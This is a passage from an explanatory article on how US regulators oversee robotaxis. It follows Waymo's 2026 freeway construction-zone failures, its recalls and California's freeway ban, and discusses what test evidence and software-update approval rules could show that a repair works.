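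An exemption is mainly a decision about equipment, such as whether a robotaxi needs a brake pedal, and doesn't establish that the vehicle will stop for a cyclist. Much of the federal oversight therefore relies on crash reports, which NHTSA has required since 2021. Reports of severe crashes are due within days. The agency is also updating its guidance on automated driving and plans to cover topics including safety cases, remote assistance and work zones. The guidance will be voluntary, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

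Some states fill part of the gap. California has the most detailed rules, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April and sets out in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and the company must also prepare a safety case.

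The mileage requirement is modest. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash shows, with 95% confidence, only that a car crashes fewer than 60 times per million miles. That limit is about 18 times the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so most of the evidence for safety has to come from the safety case.

The new reporting duties are more useful. Companies must report how many miles their cars drive, which federal crash reports leave out, as well as collisions, hard braking, system failures and cars that get stuck. Police can also send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

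Texas used to let driverless cars operate without a state permit. A 2025 law requires a company to get state authorisation before it runs them commercially, and to give the state a plan for dealing with emergency crews. The company largely vouches for its own cars by stating that they can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. The law is an improvement because Texas can suspend or restrict the authorisation if the cars endanger the public, though the state would mostly use this power after something has gone wrong.

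### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's freeway service has tested several of these powers within a year. Before it opened, California's DMV had to permit the driving, and the state's Public Utilities Commission had to permit Waymo to carry paying passengers. The commission approved freeway trips in early 2024, when Waymo had tested on San Francisco's freeways only with a safety driver, according to Axios' *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways* (2024). Waymo didn't open them to the public until November 2025. Its cars could travel at the speed limit, often 65 mph (105 km/h).

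The first known failures happened in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

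NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, gives the chronology and attributes the Bay Area failures to the software either failing to recognise the zone or putting avoidance of another hazard first. The second cause is again a problem of ranking rules. A car may reasonably cross a line of cones to escape a crash, but not to get round a minor hazard when people are working on the other side.

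Such a mistake is far worse at higher speeds. With the half-second response and braking used earlier, a car needs 85 metres to stop from 65 mph, compared with 16 metres from 25 mph.

### The June repair

Waymo stopped freeway trips after the May incidents, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might already be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

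This repair was sensible because it didn't rely on recognition alone. A worker would be much safer if a car that missed the cones still slowed when it detected barriers or machinery. But the evidence for the repair was weak, because the report describes the changes without giving test results, such as how many closures the new software had handled or how often it still failed.

The timing also limited outside scrutiny of the remedy. Waymo's first description, which NHTSA received on 17 June, mentioned only improved performance around construction zones and additional operational protocols. The fuller description is dated 2 July, a week after Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. The recall established that a defect existed, but federal law doesn't require NHTSA to approve a remedy before a company uses it, so the recall didn't establish that the repair worked.

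Public trips resumed from late July, starting in Phoenix. Waymo credited "advanced scene recognition" and changes to routing, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026). It was also reopening freeways with construction, which made the service a much harder test of the repair than avoiding those freeways would have been.

### November

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions on US 101 and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

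Cars that run the same software can make the same errors, so "isolated" is a poor description of those errors. Seven cars made the same kind of error on one day in May, and three did so on one day in November. Because errors can cluster in this way, a period without incursions is weaker evidence that a repair worked than it looks. Before the June repair, the reported incursions fell on three dates in about six months of public service, or one date every nine weeks. At that rate, a fleet that had not been repaired would have about a one-in-five chance of going the 14 weeks from late July to 5 November without another incursion.

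The incident on Interstate 280 exposed a different gap, because the June software improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car suspected that it was in a construction zone. Police can also slow traffic on an open road, where the car would have no reason to suspect one. Each repair had addressed the previous kind of failure, first closed ramps and then cones, but the cars still lacked a dependable response to a road that someone had closed or was trying to close.

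The DMV acted quickly after the Burlingame incident, and its order barring driverless Waymo cars from California's freeways took effect six days later, on 11 November. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones* (Popa, 2026) reports that the public learned of the order only on 17 November. An agency that finds an imminent hazard should tell passengers the same day.

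The order did not affect Waymo's service on surface streets. California's April rules allow limits of this kind, on location, speed, weather or fleet size. Such limits make it easier for a regulator to act early. Officials may wait too long if their only alternative to doing nothing is to close a whole service, as California did with Cruise's in 2023. The order applied only in California, but Waymo chose to stop freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well.

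Two more recalls followed on 19 November, one over how the cars handle closed freeway lanes and the other over how they handle junctions where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, and that some cars had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes, compared with the three that the DMV cited from Burlingame. The cars had reportedly already received an update for the hand-signal problem, but the freeway recall still had no final remedy on 28 November.

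### What would show that the next repair works

The DMV wants sufficient evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before it lifts the order. It has announced neither a timetable nor a pass mark. A numerical pass mark would help both the DMV and Waymo. If the new software handled 3,000 varied closures without an error, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that it fails at fewer than one in 1,000. Fifty supervised cars could encounter that many closures in a month if each met two a night. The order allows this testing because it bars only driverless operation, and Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

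Even that might not be enough. If the full fleet met 200 freeway closures a night, one failure in 1,000 would put a car among road workers every five nights on average. Waymo has said that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. That figure isn't limited to freeways, and success at a slow street closure is weak evidence that a car can handle a closed lane at 65 mph. The variety of sites also matters, because seven cars passing the same cones on one night are closer to one test than to seven.

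The DMV should also ask for separate evidence of how a car behaves after it enters a closed lane by mistake. Testers could deliberately start a car inside a closed lane on a track and measure how soon it slows down. If two cars each enter by mistake once in 10,000 closures, the one that then slows to a crawl is much less dangerous than the one that keeps going at full speed.

### Approving software that keeps changing

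Traditional approval suits a product that stays the same. An authority tests one brake, and every later brake of the same design should perform the same way. But a robotaxi company can change overnight how thousands of its cars drive, as Waymo did with the software release that caused its cars to pass stopped school buses.

UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates for vehicles in countries that apply it. The manufacturer must have an approved process for managing updates and keep track of which software each vehicle runs. Before each release, it assesses whether the change affects anything that an authority has approved, as new braking logic might but a new icon on the passenger's screen would not. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which may extend the approval or require new tests.

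The manufacturer first judges which kind of change it has made, which is hard when it has retrained a learned component. The Netherlands has proposed that authorities approve the company's process for managing AI, including its data, testing and control of changes, so that they don't have to approve each updated model again. If the authority reviewed every release, and a company released software every three weeks while each review took six, the authority would soon be examining versions that no car was running. Approving the process would avoid this backlog, but a company with a sound process can still release a bad update.

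A reasonable compromise is to allow routine updates if the car passes a fixed set of tests plus some that the authority keeps secret, and to release them to a small part of the fleet first. The company could judge such a trial by a safety performance indicator, such as late detections of cyclists. At the rate in the earlier example of 3,000 cars, a trial on 150 of them would normally produce about ten late detections a week. If a bad update roughly doubled that, to 21, the company would have good reason to stop the trial after one week, with the other 2,850 cars still on the old software.

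End-to-end systems, which use a single model for the whole driving task, make it harder to find out what went wrong. Japan warned the UN group in October that the decisions of such systems can be difficult to observe, reproduce or trace to a cause after an accident. It proposed identifying the issues first, then considering requirements specific to these systems, and only then amending the rules. In the meantime, an authority could require the company to keep the exact software and sensor data from any serious incident, so investigators can rerun the event with one thing changed, such as the position of a cone.
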